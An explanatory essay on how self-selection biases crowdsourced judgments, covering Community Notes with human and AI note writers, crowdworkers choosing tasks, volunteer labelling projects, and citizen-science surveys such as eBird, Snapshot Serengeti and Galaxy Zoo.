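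People use Community Notes to compare the political parties. Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study that found 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans flagged as misleading as posts by Democrats. The study counted a post as misleading when contributors with diverse views agreed that it was, and did not find Republicans meaningfully overrepresented among X's users. It concluded that political bias among raters could not explain the gap.

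The agreement requirement is a good safeguard against mistaken notes, but it applies only after someone has chosen a post and written a note about it. The ratio could therefore come from a real difference in what the two parties' supporters post, a difference in what contributors look for, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to check a random sample of posts, including those without notes.

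### Raters who prefer notes from one side

Contributors also choose which notes to rate. Truong and colleagues studied the effect of this choice by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. They set the true helpfulness and viewpoint of every note, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Their main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly across notes and raters as on X.

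In a smaller test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm left 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. In the main simulations, where each rater rated only some of the notes, it usually left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. Missing ratings may not explain the whole difference, because the notes in the main simulations also varied more in helpfulness.

When raters preferred notes from their own side, the algorithm left more of the helpful notes unpublished, and more of the notes it published were unhelpful. A preference for notes from the other side reduced both errors, although many helpful notes still went unpublished. This fits the reasoning behind the algorithm, since praise from an opponent is better evidence that a note is helpful than praise from an ally.

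Either preference made sabotage easier. Truong and colleagues added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes with one political leaning. These saboteurs needed to make up only 5% to 19% of all raters to keep 90% of the targeted notes from appearing, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they preferred to rate. The algorithm was hardest to sabotage when honest raters were not polarised and ignored a note's side when choosing what to rate.

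The error rates depend on assumptions about how people behave, so they don't measure how often X makes these mistakes. The Birdwatch figures on fact-checking show that contributors prefer to write about opponents' posts, but choosing whose notes to rate is a different decision, so the figures don't show which preference is more realistic.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

AI writers also choose which posts to write notes on, but from a narrower selection. Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X sent it posts that enough users had reported as potentially misleading. Software searched the web and X for evidence, and a language model then determined whether to write a note. The model classified 29% of the posts as not needing a note and another 7% as having too little evidence to write one.

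The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. 42,521 contributors rated these notes 108,169 times. X labels AI notes, so raters could tell them from human ones.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown to all users | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score, all raters | 0.25 | 0.24 |
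| Average helpfulness score, common raters only | 0.21 | 0.18 |

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), which covers every AI writer on X from September 2025 to March 2026, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. This seems to contradict the second row, but much of the AI writers' lead may come from the posts they write about. People can write notes on any post, including posts that hardly anyone sees, and on the posts that Li and Bakker's system chose, human notes succeeded about twice as often as human notes in general. Other AI writers may also be better than Li and Bakker's.

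Even on the same posts, human notes had a head start. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had reported it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings and get a more prominent position, and shrinkage then limits the later notes' scores.

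To remove this advantage, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from contributors who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts, or about eight ratings per note. When they reran X's scoring algorithm on these ratings, AI notes now had the higher average score. After allowing for differences between posts, their lead was 0.019, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

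With this method, the same people judge every note on a post, and each note gets the same number of ratings. A more lenient audience therefore can't favour one note, and shrinkage no longer penalises later notes for having fewer ratings. The notes also respond to the same post, so neither the AI notes nor the human ones benefit from easier subjects. However, because eight ratings are so few, hardly any notes passed X's threshold. X's rules would have published 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

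### What common raters can't correct

Using the same raters doesn't remove the effects of order. Li and Bakker point out that what a rater learns from the first note they read may affect how they judge the second, and that the data do not show which note a rater read first. A note written later may also be better because its writer could cite news reports that did not exist when the earlier note appeared.

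The common raters may be a self-selected sample, because people's opinion of the first note can affect whether they rate the second. Suppose 100 contributors rate a human note and 60 find it helpful. An equally good AI note appears later. Only a quarter of those 60 rate it, because the post already has a good note, but half of the other 40 do. That leaves 35 common raters, of whom 15, or 43%, liked the human note. If 60% of the 35 like the AI note, it looks much better than the human note even though the two are equally good.

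Nobody has shown that contributors behave this way. Li and Bakker found that common raters resembled other raters in generosity and political leaning, but that comparison could miss the problem, which concerns how people react to a particular note.

Comparing notes written at about the same time reduces the effect of which note came first, without requiring that the same people rated both. Among notes written within 30 minutes of each other, AI notes had an average score of 0.28 and human notes 0.24, and X showed 22% of the AI notes and 21% of the human notes. Only 102 AI notes had a human note that close in time. AI notes also scored slightly higher within 60- and 90-minute windows, but X did not show a larger share of them. The score difference in the 60-minute window could be due to chance.

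A direct comparison also suggests that AI notes have a modest lead over human notes. In 21,978 cases, the same contributor rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Contributors rated the two notes equally 71% of the time and rated the AI note higher in 54% of the remaining cases. On the Elo scale that arenas use, this is a lead of about 31 points. On posts with both kinds of note, AI notes also had a higher average share of helpful ratings among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters alike, so the lead did not come from only one political side.

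These comparisons leave out the posts that the AI system never tried to annotate. During the same three months, people wrote notes on 119,526 other posts. Li and Bakker compared a sample of these with the posts their system had chosen. Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience made up about 5% of the posts the system chose and 1% of those that only humans had annotated. Videos were also more common among the posts the system chose.

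Human contributors sometimes wrote useful notes on posts that the system had skipped for lack of evidence. Of these posts, 45% received a human note, and 12% received one that X published. Among the sports posts in this group, 94% received a human note. People may already know about a match or a player, or may know where to find evidence.

Human contributors also seem better at judging when a correction is worth writing. When raters found a note less than fully helpful, they marked AI notes as unnecessary 37% of the time and human notes 26% of the time. The AI notes were often unnecessary because the system had taken a joke or a personal opinion literally. Comparing notes on the same post misses part of the human advantage, because a contributor who recognises a joke and writes nothing leaves no note to compare.

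### How X directs its volunteers' attention

R Street found that AI systems wrote 7.4% of all notes over the seven months it studied. By June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, according to Miller and colleagues. Counting human and AI notes together, X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers joined a year earlier.

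Users' requests determine which posts AI writers can work on. X sorts these posts into four feeds. The smallest contains about 430 posts a day, each with requests for a note from several users. The largest contains about 24,400, including posts with only indirect requests, such as a user asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. Even the largest feed contains only 73% of the posts that have published notes written by people, so AI writers can't work on the rest.

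X also gives AI writers a reason to avoid difficult cases. It limits how many notes each writer may submit using a score, which is the share of the writer's notes that X publishes minus the share that raters reject. A writer that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, while one that scores 20% can submit 500. X can use a version of the score that leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, to avoid penalising writers for covering posts that few people see. But a writer that took on many posts where left and right were unlikely to agree could still lose much of its quota.

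The Community Writer makes this selection with a model that predicts whether a post will receive a published note. The model drops 83% of the posts in the largest feed before the system tries to write anything. This saves raters' time, but it reduces the system's coverage of posts that have published human notes from 73% to 56%. The model learned from posts that had received published notes, so if contributors neglected some subjects in the past, it may steer the Community Writer away from them now.

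Miller and colleagues have good reason to save raters' time, because a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X can publish it, and 54% of the undecided notes have fewer. The Community Writer therefore checks the ratings of its notes every minute and deletes those unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. If raters arrive at random, even a note that 70% of them would like has a 2.7% chance that its first three ratings are all unfavourable. The system requires more confidence to delete a note that early, which should limit such mistakes.

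The Community Writer's notes receive 22% of all ratings, although they make up 52% of the notes that X publishes. This is strong evidence that the system saves volunteers' time, but weaker evidence that its notes are better, because deleting a failing note stops people from rating it further.

Researchers can account for the deletions more easily than for volunteers' choices, because the system deletes notes based on ratings they have already received, and its code is public. A contributor who reads a note but doesn't rate it leaves no record of why.

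Among posts with a published note in June 2026, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. But some contributors may never have seen the post or may have had no interest in its subject, which would produce the same data. Another 30% of the posts had only human notes, including some on fast-moving news and on subjects that require an understanding of context.

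## Paid and volunteer crowd workers who pick their own tasks

X can't make its volunteers rate anything. An organiser who pays people to label data could assign items to each worker, but some crowdwork sites, including Mechanical Turk, let workers browse the available jobs and choose among them. The usual justification is that people know more about their own abilities than a manager does.

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler made this argument in 2002 to explain how volunteers could produce free software and digital books without managers or prices to direct them. People differ greatly in talent, education and experience, and each person knows best what they are good at and how much they feel like doing a job today. A manager has only a rough idea of this, from things like formal credentials, and can assign only people on the payroll, while the best person for a task may work somewhere else.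 If a large crowd can see all the tasks, that person can come forward.

Benkler conceded that people sometimes misjudge their own abilities, so a project needs checks, such as having several people do the same task and averaging the results. Misjudgments matter more when a task takes a rare skill than when most people can do it.

One of Benkler's examples is Project Gutenberg, whose volunteers turn out-of-copyright books into digital texts and choose which books to work on. If nobody picks a book, the library lacks it, but the other books are no worse. In evaluation, however, if raters skip the difficult answers, the chatbot's overall score is wrong. Benkler's argument is about who should do a task, and it doesn't show that every task will get done. Project Gutenberg partly dealt with this by showing how many times volunteers had proofread each book and encouraging people to choose books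 with low numbers. A rating platform could do the same with the number of ratings each answer has.

Letting raters choose items could improve ratings if they pick ones they understand. It could also lead raters to put in more effort, or weaker raters to drop out. An organiser may be able to get some of these gains without letting raters choose.

Suppose a doctor and a lawyer judge 200 chatbot answers, half of them medical and half legal. Each is right 95% of the time in their own field and 60% of the time outside it. If the organiser assigns the answers at random, they will be right 77.5% of the time on average. If each chooses answers in their own field, this rises to 95%, but an organiser who knows their professions can get the same result by sending the medical answers to the doctor and the legal ones to the lawyer. Letting raters choose therefore improves the matching of raters to answers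 only when they know something about themselves that the organiser doesn't, for example that the lawyer used to be a nurse.

### Programmers who chose how to work

In *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2012) tested whether people work harder under an arrangement they prefer. The experiment ran on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write software for clients. Over ten days, 1,040 programmers worked on the same task for NASA, writing an algorithm to choose the contents of a space mission's medical kit. They worked in online groups of 20. In some groups everyone competed alone, and in others four teams of five competed against each other.

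The researchers ranked the programmers by skill, paired neighbours in the ranking, and randomly put one member of each pair in a "sorted" half and the other in an "unsorted" half. They asked only the sorted half whether they would rather compete alone or join a team. About half preferred to compete alone, about a third preferred a team, and the rest were indifferent. The researchers gave those with a preference what they wanted and put the indifferent ones in teams. Each unsorted partner got the same arrangement without being asked. The two halves therefore had the same mix of skills under each arrangement, but everyone in the sorted half had an arrangement that suited them.

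| | Average hours, sorted | Average hours, unsorted | Average submissions, sorted | Average submissions, unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing alone | 14.9 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| In a team | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Among those who competed alone, sorted programmers worked more than twice as long as unsorted ones. The difference of 8.3 hours is close to the effect of a $1,000 prize, which added about 9 hours when the researchers offered it to randomly chosen groups. The difference in teams was only 2.6 hours and could be due to chance. Participants reported their own hours, but the website's records show that sorted programmers competing alone also made nearly twice as many submissions as unsorted ones. Sorted teams made fewer submissions than unsorted ones, perhaps because they coordinated better.

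Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills -- Or just a Taste for Competition?*, report that sorting by preference also doubled problem-solving performance in the individual contest. The extra hours explained the whole gain. The effect of sorting by skill was about a tenth as large. This supports Benkler's point about motivation, but it can't show whether people pick tasks that suit their abilities, because the researchers matched the two halves on skill.

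Some of the extra effort may have come just from being asked. The researchers checked this using participants who had said they were indifferent, and estimated that being asked made almost no difference to hours worked. But the 95% interval runs from about 9 hours fewer to 9 hours more, so the effect could be as large as the whole gain.

Preference alone does not seem to explain why the sorted programmers worked longer. About half of the unsorted programmers who competed alone presumably preferred to do so. If that half had averaged 14.9 hours, as the sorted competitors did, the average for all unsorted competitors would have been at least about 7.5 hours, but it was 6.6. Sampling error could explain the shortfall, but only if those who did not prefer competing did very little work. Another possibility is that keen rivals spur each other on, since competitors could see the scores of everyone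 in their group, and everyone in the sorted groups had asked to compete.

The TopCoder programmers chose how they worked, but they all worked on the same problem. An organiser could let raters choose, for example, whether to work alone or in pairs, and still draw the answers they rate at random. If the TopCoder result carries over to rating, raters would put in more effort without choosing the sample.

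The experiment can't show whether people judge better when they choose the items. To test that, an organiser could ask every rater to pick 100 chatbot answers, then randomly assign half the raters to rate their own picks and the other half to rate the picks of someone with similar skills. Both groups would judge the same kinds of answer, so easier picks would not explain why the first group agreed more often with expert verdicts, if it did. Timing the raters would help to show whether any gain came from effort or knowledge. A third group, rating answers drawn at random, would show which kinds of answer the choosers avoided.

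### Volunteers who leave when they do badly

Quizz, a system built by Google researchers Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014), recruited unpaid contributors through online advertisements, such as one for a quiz on disease symptoms. It relied partly on the weaker contributors giving up. People answered multiple-choice questions. Some had known answers and measured how much each person knew. To learn the answers to the others, the system relied on people who had done well on the known ones. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked on an advertisement and 4,091 of them answered at least one question. The eight quizzes covered medicine, music and film.

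The system measured each contribution in bits, the standard unit of information. For a question with *n* options and a person who is right with probability *q*, each answer is worth:

information = log₂ *n* + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*) / (*n* − 1))

With four options, an answer from someone who guesses provides no information. An answer from someone who is right 70% of the time provides 0.64 bits, and one from someone who is right 90% of the time provides 1.37 bits. A person's total contribution is the information per answer times the number of answers. Since a short record isn't enough to estimate someone's accuracy reliably, the system averaged over the values of *q* that could have produced it. Before each question, it also calculated whether to test the person again or to ask a question whose answer was unknown.

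The system sent Google's advertising service a value for each visitor's contributions, and the service then showed the advertisements in places that had supplied good contributors. For the medical quizzes, these places included the Mayo Clinic and HealthLine websites, whose readers were mostly well-informed members of the public. Over the month, the share of visitors who answered at least one question rose from about 20% to 51%.

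To test the targeting, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich ran two campaigns with the same budget for the same quiz. One used keywords related to the topic and sent feedback to the advertising service, while the other used general keywords and sent none. Each attracted roughly the same number of visitors, but the targeted campaign produced 2,866 answers and the other 279. The targeted answers contained 7,560 bits of information in total, compared with 610 for the other campaign, and each targeted answer contained about a fifth more information on average. Targeting therefore helped mainly by finding people willing to answer many questions, and only slightly by finding people who knew more.

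Weaker volunteers tended to leave sooner. Those who answered many questions got a larger share right, and a wrong answer made volunteers more likely to quit. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich also hired workers on Mechanical Turk for 5 cents a question and on another site for an hourly wage, both with a bonus for doing well. Most paid workers did little better than guessing, and the weak ones kept answering. The best of the paid workers got 68% right over 40 questions.

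This comparison doesn't show that pay makes people less accurate, because the paid workers didn't come through the targeted advertisements. The pattern among the unpaid visitors is better evidence that weak contributors leave. Learning may explain part of that pattern, because some versions of the quiz showed the correct answer after each question.

When the researchers randomly varied what visitors saw, showing the correct answer increased the number of answers by about 15% and also increased the total information. Showing people a running count of their correct answers produced about 9% more answers but about 2% less information, apparently because it also encouraged people who knew little about the subject to keep answering.

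People who rate chatbots often can't tell when they have made a mistake, so an overconfident rater has no particular reason to leave. An organiser could mix in some answers that experts have already graded and show raters how they did. This would work for factual errors but would be risky for judgments about offence, where people from different groups may object to different things, as they seemed to in STAR. Raters who disagreed with the experts might leave even if they had noticed something the experts missed.

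Recruiting willing experts also produced uneven coverage. The quiz on disease symptoms received 11,088 answers from 569 people, or 19 each, while the one on artists and their albums received 1,548 from 310 people, or five each. Settling a question with 99% confidence cost 2 cents for disease symptoms and 54 cents for matching artists to songs, because the advertising service could not find people who knew songs from enough genres. An organiser who spent money where good answers were cheapest would learn far more about symptoms than about songs.

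### The order in which tasks appear

Raters can only choose from the tasks they see. On Mechanical Turk, workers search through job listings that they can sort in several ways. For *Task Search in a Human Computation Market*, Chilton, Horton and colleagues (2010) paid workers to describe how they searched. They also repeatedly copied 36 pages of search results to measure how quickly jobs disappeared under different sort orders. An organiser can make the same measurement on any list of tasks. If items near the top disappear faster than similar items further down, their position affects which ones get done.

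Suppose a platform lists the newest chatbot answers first and most raters work in the afternoon. By then, newer answers have pushed the previous night's down the list, so fewer raters see them. If people ask about medical emergencies mostly at night, the answers to those questions will receive too few ratings, even though no rater avoided them on purpose.

This bias is easier to correct than one that depends on what raters think of an answer. The platform has a record of where each answer appeared on the list and for how long, so it can estimate how position affects the probability that an answer is selected and weight the ratings accordingly. It could also shuffle the list separately for each rater, so that no kind of answer is always near the bottom.

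Participation in an Icelandic labelling project fell for tasks later in the sequence. For *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) asked volunteers to check comments from an Icelandic blogging site for 25 qualities, such as hate speech, politeness and various emotions. The language model GPT-4o mini had already rated about 800,000 comments. For each task, the researchers planned to offer 1,200 comments, most of which the model had rated as very likely or very unlikely to have the relevant quality. Volunteers worked on one task at a time and could skip comments. The table shows seven of the 25 tasks, with agreement between volunteers in the last column, again on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1.

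| Task | Comments labelled | Comments with two or more labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, neutral or negative | 1,099 | 837 | 0.61 |
| Toxicity | 981 | 585 | 0.52 |
| Hate speech | 877 | 429 | 0.61 |
| Politeness | 749 | 286 | 0.67 |
| Disgust | 355 | 32 | 0.86 |
| Indignation | 354 | 26 | 0.33 |
| Contempt | 342 | 37 | 0.77 |

Counting repeat labels, toxicity received about 1,970 labels and contempt about 380. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues think that volunteers may have become tired or prioritised certain tasks. The researchers had recruited most volunteers through Facebook groups, with advertisements about training models to detect hate speech and other harmful behaviour, which probably drew people to those tasks. They also told volunteers to do only the tasks they felt comfortable with. Because everyone saw the tasks in the same order, the researchers can't separate the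 effect of position from the effect of interest. They recommend randomising the order in future.

The shortage of labels also makes it hard to judge their quality. Disgust has the highest agreement of all 25 tasks and indignation one of the lowest, but each figure depends on about 30 comments. The paper's text also gives a different figure for disgust, 0.92. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that researchers tended to measure agreement on too few items to support sound conclusions.

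### When a few people supply most of the labels

The Icelandic volunteers could also stop whenever they liked. The 170 volunteers averaged 114 labels each, but the median was 27.5, so the more active half supplied at least about 88% of the labels. Contributions to Anthropic's red-team exercise were similarly concentrated.

Quality may benefit when a few people do much of the work. In Quizz, the people who contributed most were also more accurate, and limiting everyone to ten answers would have lost much of their knowledge. But the Icelandic volunteers' task had no known answers, so there was no way to check whether the busiest volunteers were also the best. The researchers told them there were no strictly right or wrong answers and asked for their personal judgment, so it matters more that the labels come from many people.

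When a few people supply many of the labels, their influence can also be hard to detect. Suppose one volunteer supplies 40% of the labels for contempt and marks almost every joke about politicians as contemptuous. A model trained on these labels will learn to do the same. If the developer tests it on labels set aside at random, about 40% of those will also come from that volunteer, so the model will score well partly by copying one person's habit. Testing it on labels from people who contributed nothing to the training data would reveal the problem.

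To do this, the developer has to know who supplied each label. Klie and colleagues found that publications often failed to report properly who did the labelling and how the researchers organised it. Someone who downloads a dataset from such a publication may be unable to tell whether its labels came from hundreds of people or mostly from a handful who chose to keep labelling.

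## Citizen science: choosing where to look versus being handed an image

In citizen science, members of the public collect or classify data for research, and projects differ in how much they let volunteers choose. On eBird, birdwatchers decide where and when to look, then submit a checklist of the birds they found. On iNaturalist, people post photographs or sound recordings of any wild organism. Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers to sort galaxies by shape, and Snapshot Serengeti asks them to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Volunteers choose to join these last two projects, but they classify whichever images the website shows them.

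| Who decides | iNaturalist | eBird | Galaxy Zoo and Snapshot Serengeti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to take part and when to stop | Volunteer | Volunteer | Volunteer |
| Where and when to observe | Volunteer | Volunteer | Organiser |
| Which of the things in view to report | Volunteer | Organiser, if the checklist is complete | Organiser |

### Complete checklists

An iNaturalist photograph shows that a species was in a particular place. If a place has no photographs of a species, perhaps the species is absent, nobody went there, or visitors saw it and didn't photograph it. *iNaturalist accelerates biodiversity research* describes a workaround in which researchers count the other species that an observer recorded. Someone who photographed 40 other plants but no orchids probably didn't see an orchid, though they may not care for orchids.

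eBird lets observers mark a checklist as complete, which means that it includes every species they could detect and identify. Researchers can then infer a zero for every species that isn't on it, as *Comparing N-mixture models and GLMMs for relative abundance estimation* explains. Suppose birdwatchers submit 100 lists from a forest and 20 of them mention a woodpecker. If the lists are complete, observers found woodpeckers on 20% of visits. If people listed only the highlights, the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

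Complete checklists also record effort. *Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data* (Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues, 2021) uses the start time, duration, distance travelled, number of observers, and whether they moved or stayed in one place. If a species is missing from a three-hour list at dawn, that is better evidence of its absence than if it is missing from a ten-minute list at noon.

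Even a complete checklist may come from someone who went out to find one particular bird. Lists with fewer than five species often come from such searches, so *Comparing the reliability of relative bird abundance indices* dropped them. But short lists also come from places with few birds, so this filter can make poor habitats look richer than they are.

### Birds that observers miss

Observers overlook birds that are there, so the share of sites where someone has seen a species is usually too low as an estimate of where it lives. Occupancy models estimate two probabilities separately. One is ψ, the probability that the species is present at a site, and the other is *p*, the probability that a visit detects it if it is present. After *k* independent visits:

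P(seen at least once) = ψ × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)

Suppose a species is present at 40% of sites and observers detect it on half of their visits to those sites. They will have seen it at 20% of all sites after one visit, 30% after two and 35% after three. If the chance of detection varies between visits, the term (1 − *p*)^*k* becomes the product of the chances of missing the species on each visit.

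A researcher can use repeat visits to work out both the probability that the bird lives at a site and the probability that a visit detects it. Suppose the first visits to 1,000 sites find the bird at 200. The second visits find it again at 100 of those 200, so a visit detects it half the time. The 200 sites from the first round are therefore about half of the sites where it lives, which puts the total at about 400. The chatbot operator had only two counts, 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, which were too few for this kind of calculation.

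The estimate is wrong if the bird is easier to detect at some sites than at others. Suppose observers have a 90% chance of detecting it on each visit at half of its 400 sites and a 10% chance at the rest. They still find it at 200 sites on the first visit, but they find it again at 164 of those on the second, because most are easy sites. The detection rate then appears to be 82%, which gives an estimate of 244 sites instead of 400. Recording effort helps because a model can then adjust for the time of day or the length of the visit, but it can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Observers' detection rates also change over time, and *Modeling intra-observer variation in species detections* (2026) found that allowing for each eBird user's year-to-year changes improved predictions for most species.

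Visits also have to be independent of what earlier visitors found, but birdwatchers often break this rule. *The influence of rare birds on observer effort* examined 273 occasions when someone found a rare bird. The number of eBird checklists from the area rose above its usual level, then fell below it once the bird had gone.

The calculation also assumes that nobody reports a bird that isn't there. eBird's reviewers ask for evidence of unlikely sightings, but Johnston and colleagues note that plausible mistakes get through and that it's impossible to tell from the data how common they are.

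### How much each practice helps

Johnston and colleagues tested these practices on two birds in the southeastern United States. The wood thrush is fairly common and has a distinctive song, while the chuck-will's-widow is camouflaged and calls at night. They trained models on eBird checklists from 2018, first with some of the information removed and then with one refinement added at a time, and repeated most of this 25 times on random subsets. They tested the predictions on checklists from 2017 and on the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which observers make three-minute counts at stops along 25-mile routes.

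For the wood thrush, complete checklists made the largest difference. Models that used only sightings or only incomplete lists did much worse than the rest. For the chuck-will's-widow, including effort in the model helped most, mainly because the time of day strongly affects whether anyone hears the bird. The lack of complete checklists affected occupancy models less, although the researchers considered their test of those models weaker.

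Spatial thinning, which keeps only some of the lists from heavily visited places, made little difference. Johnston and colleagues think this is because the region had plenty of data from all the relevant habitats. Using all the refinements together gave the best results. The advantage shrank with smaller samples, since filtering discards data, but the refined model never did worse than the raw-data model.

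Thinning mattered much more in *Incorporating Data Sets With Multiple Sources of Uncertainty*, a study of the wood thrush and three rarer warblers. Models without a step like thinning tended to do far worse, although the Canada warbler was a partial exception. Researchers therefore can't assume that uneven coverage is harmless in one region because it was harmless in another.

The same study compared eBird with two kinds of organised survey, the Breeding Bird Survey and breeding bird atlases. eBird had the highest detection rate for all four species. Wood thrushes appeared in 26% of its observations, against 18% in the source with the lowest rate. For the Canada warbler, the figures were 1.7% and 0.37%. eBird's rates were closer to those of the surveys when the researchers kept only lists from observers who had stayed in one place, so part of the gap arises because people who walk further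 see more. Some of the rest may arise because birdwatchers go where they expect to find birds.

### Choosing places because of what is there

Diggle, Menezes and Su (2010) analysed this problem under the name preferential sampling, where the choice of places depends on the quantity the researcher wants to measure. It is the spatial version of ratings that are missing not at random. *Preferential sampling for presence/absence data and for fusion of presence/absence data* (2018) gives a standard example in which pollution monitors are placed only in polluted areas, so a map based on their readings shows high pollution everywhere.

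In the statisticians' model, the density of observations at a place *x* depends on the true value there, *S*(*x*):

density of observations at *x* = exp(α + β × *S*(*x*))

Here α sets the overall number of observations and β the strength of the preference. *MCEM and SAEM Algorithms for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2021) explains that sampling is not preferential when β is zero, and that people observe places with high values more often when β is positive. If β is 1.5, a place gets about 4.5 times as many observations as one whose value is one unit lower. If the true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average of the observed values will be too high by β × σ², however many observations there are.

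The correction treats the locations as evidence by fitting one hidden surface to both the readings and the density of the observations. If readings tend to be higher where observations are dense, the model lowers its estimates for the empty areas. This works only if the surface helps explain where people observe, because an area may be empty for unrelated reasons, such as having no roads.

Kim, Calhoun and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping urban heat from citizen-collected data*, applied this idea to about 10,000 home weather stations in North Carolina. People in wealthier neighbourhoods are more likely to own a station, and those neighbourhoods also tend to be cooler, so an uncorrected map understates the heat in poorer ones. This bias can arise even if owners never thought about temperature when buying a station. To separate preference from population, the researchers assumed that, without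 preference, the number of stations in an area would be proportional to the number of residents.

The researchers checked the results against heat maps from a separate campaign, in which volunteers carried sensors along routes that the organisers set in advance. The correction raised the average afternoon correlation across four cities from 0.26 to 0.43, but the corrected estimates still account for less than a fifth of the variation in the maps. Without the assigned routes, the researchers would not have known how much the correction had helped or how much error was left.

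### Images that the website chooses

Snapshot Serengeti's organisers chose the camera sites themselves. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015), in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, divided part of Tanzania's Serengeti National Park into 225 cells of five square kilometres. They put a camera on the nearest suitable tree to the centre of each cell, so nobody could favour a waterhole popular with lions. They also logged the days on which each camera worked, so if a camera recorded no lions in a month of operation, that is evidence about how often lions passed it. The organisers still limited what the survey could find by mounting the cameras about 50 centimetres above the ground to photograph medium and large animals, so it reveals little about mice.

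By 2013 the cameras had taken 1.2 million sets of one to three photographs. The website showed each set to several volunteers and had three rules for stopping early:

- the first five volunteers all clicked "nothing here"
- ten volunteers in total clicked "nothing here"
- ten volunteers named the same species.

Otherwise it stopped after 25 volunteers had named a species. The most common answer became the final one. Images with an animal received 26 votes on average, partly because volunteers classified images faster than the cameras took them.

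Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016), in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, compared the volunteers' final answers with those of experts on 3,829 randomly chosen images and found that they agreed on 97.9%. Five volunteers per image would have been enough for 90%. But accuracy was much lower for some rarer animals. The volunteers were always right when they answered giraffe, but only 70% of the time when they answered jackal and 50% when they answered aardwolf. The overall figure mostly reflects common animals, so a researcher who studies aardwolves can't rely on it. Nor does the 97.9% figure apply to other projects. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* reports 93.5% for a similar project in the Amazon.

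The stopping rules can also remove images of animals from the data. If each volunteer has a 20% chance of overlooking an animal, the first five will all miss it about once in 3,000 images. If the animal is so well hidden that the chance is 70%, they will all miss it about one time in six, and the ten-vote rule will remove most of the remaining images of such animals. The experts checked images that contained animals, apparently as judged by the volunteers, so the 97.9% figure does not measure these misses.

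Snapshot Serengeti had no "don't know" button because people had overused one in an early test. In an experiment that Eckman and her co-authors describe, labellers hardly used the button, so its effect seems to depend on the task. Without the button, hard images get conflicting answers instead of missing ones. Swanson and colleagues found that images with more disagreement were more often labelled wrongly, so organisers can send those images to experts.

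Galaxy Zoo's first volunteers classified images from a large telescope survey. *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) reports that about 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications, which agreed with those of professional astronomers about 90% of the time. Volunteers were assigned their images but still misjudged some of them. *Galaxy Zoo* (2011) describes how they tended to call distant galaxies elliptical and reported too many anticlockwise spirals. When the organisers added mirror images of some galaxies, volunteers favoured "anticlockwise" for these too. If more galaxies did turn anticlockwise, the mirror images would have shown more clockwise spirals.

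An organiser can run such a test only by controlling which images people see, and people may behave differently during the test. The project's first paper, *Galaxy Zoo* (2008), found that volunteers became more careful during the bias study. The organisers therefore couldn't compare the new answers with earlier ones, and used answers from the same period instead.

Volunteers still decide how much to do. In *Cosmic Collisions I* (2026), a project with 14,691 objects to classify, 44 people supplied 37.6% of the classifications. Work was similarly concentrated among Anthropic's red-teamers, but a red-teamer who makes hundreds of attempts on a favourite subject skews the dataset towards it, whereas a volunteer who receives galaxies from a website can't choose to classify only spirals. A prolific volunteer's mistakes can still affect many galaxies, which is one reason for the project to estimate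 each volunteer's reliability and weight their votes by it.

The organiser also decides how to spread the votes. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) describes a recent round of the project in which one set of galaxies received at least 40 votes each. For a second set, software could stop the voting early when it was confident of the answer, and 22.6% of those galaxies still reached 40 votes. *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) describes an earlier round in which most galaxies received at least five votes and a selected few received more than 30. Giving every galaxy more than 30 votes would have added several years to the work.

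### Sending volunteers to the gaps

An organiser who can't assign places can try to persuade people to visit the neglected ones. In March 2015, eBird began testing a game called Avicaching in two counties in New York State. Players earned points for visiting places with few checklists. *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*, by Xue, Davies and colleagues, addresses the problem of how to set the points. They used past visits to predict how much of their effort people would move from one place to another, given the distance and the reward, and then calculated the rewards that would make coverage most even. They report that the game shifted effort to under-sampled areas and that the extra data improved maps of where species live.

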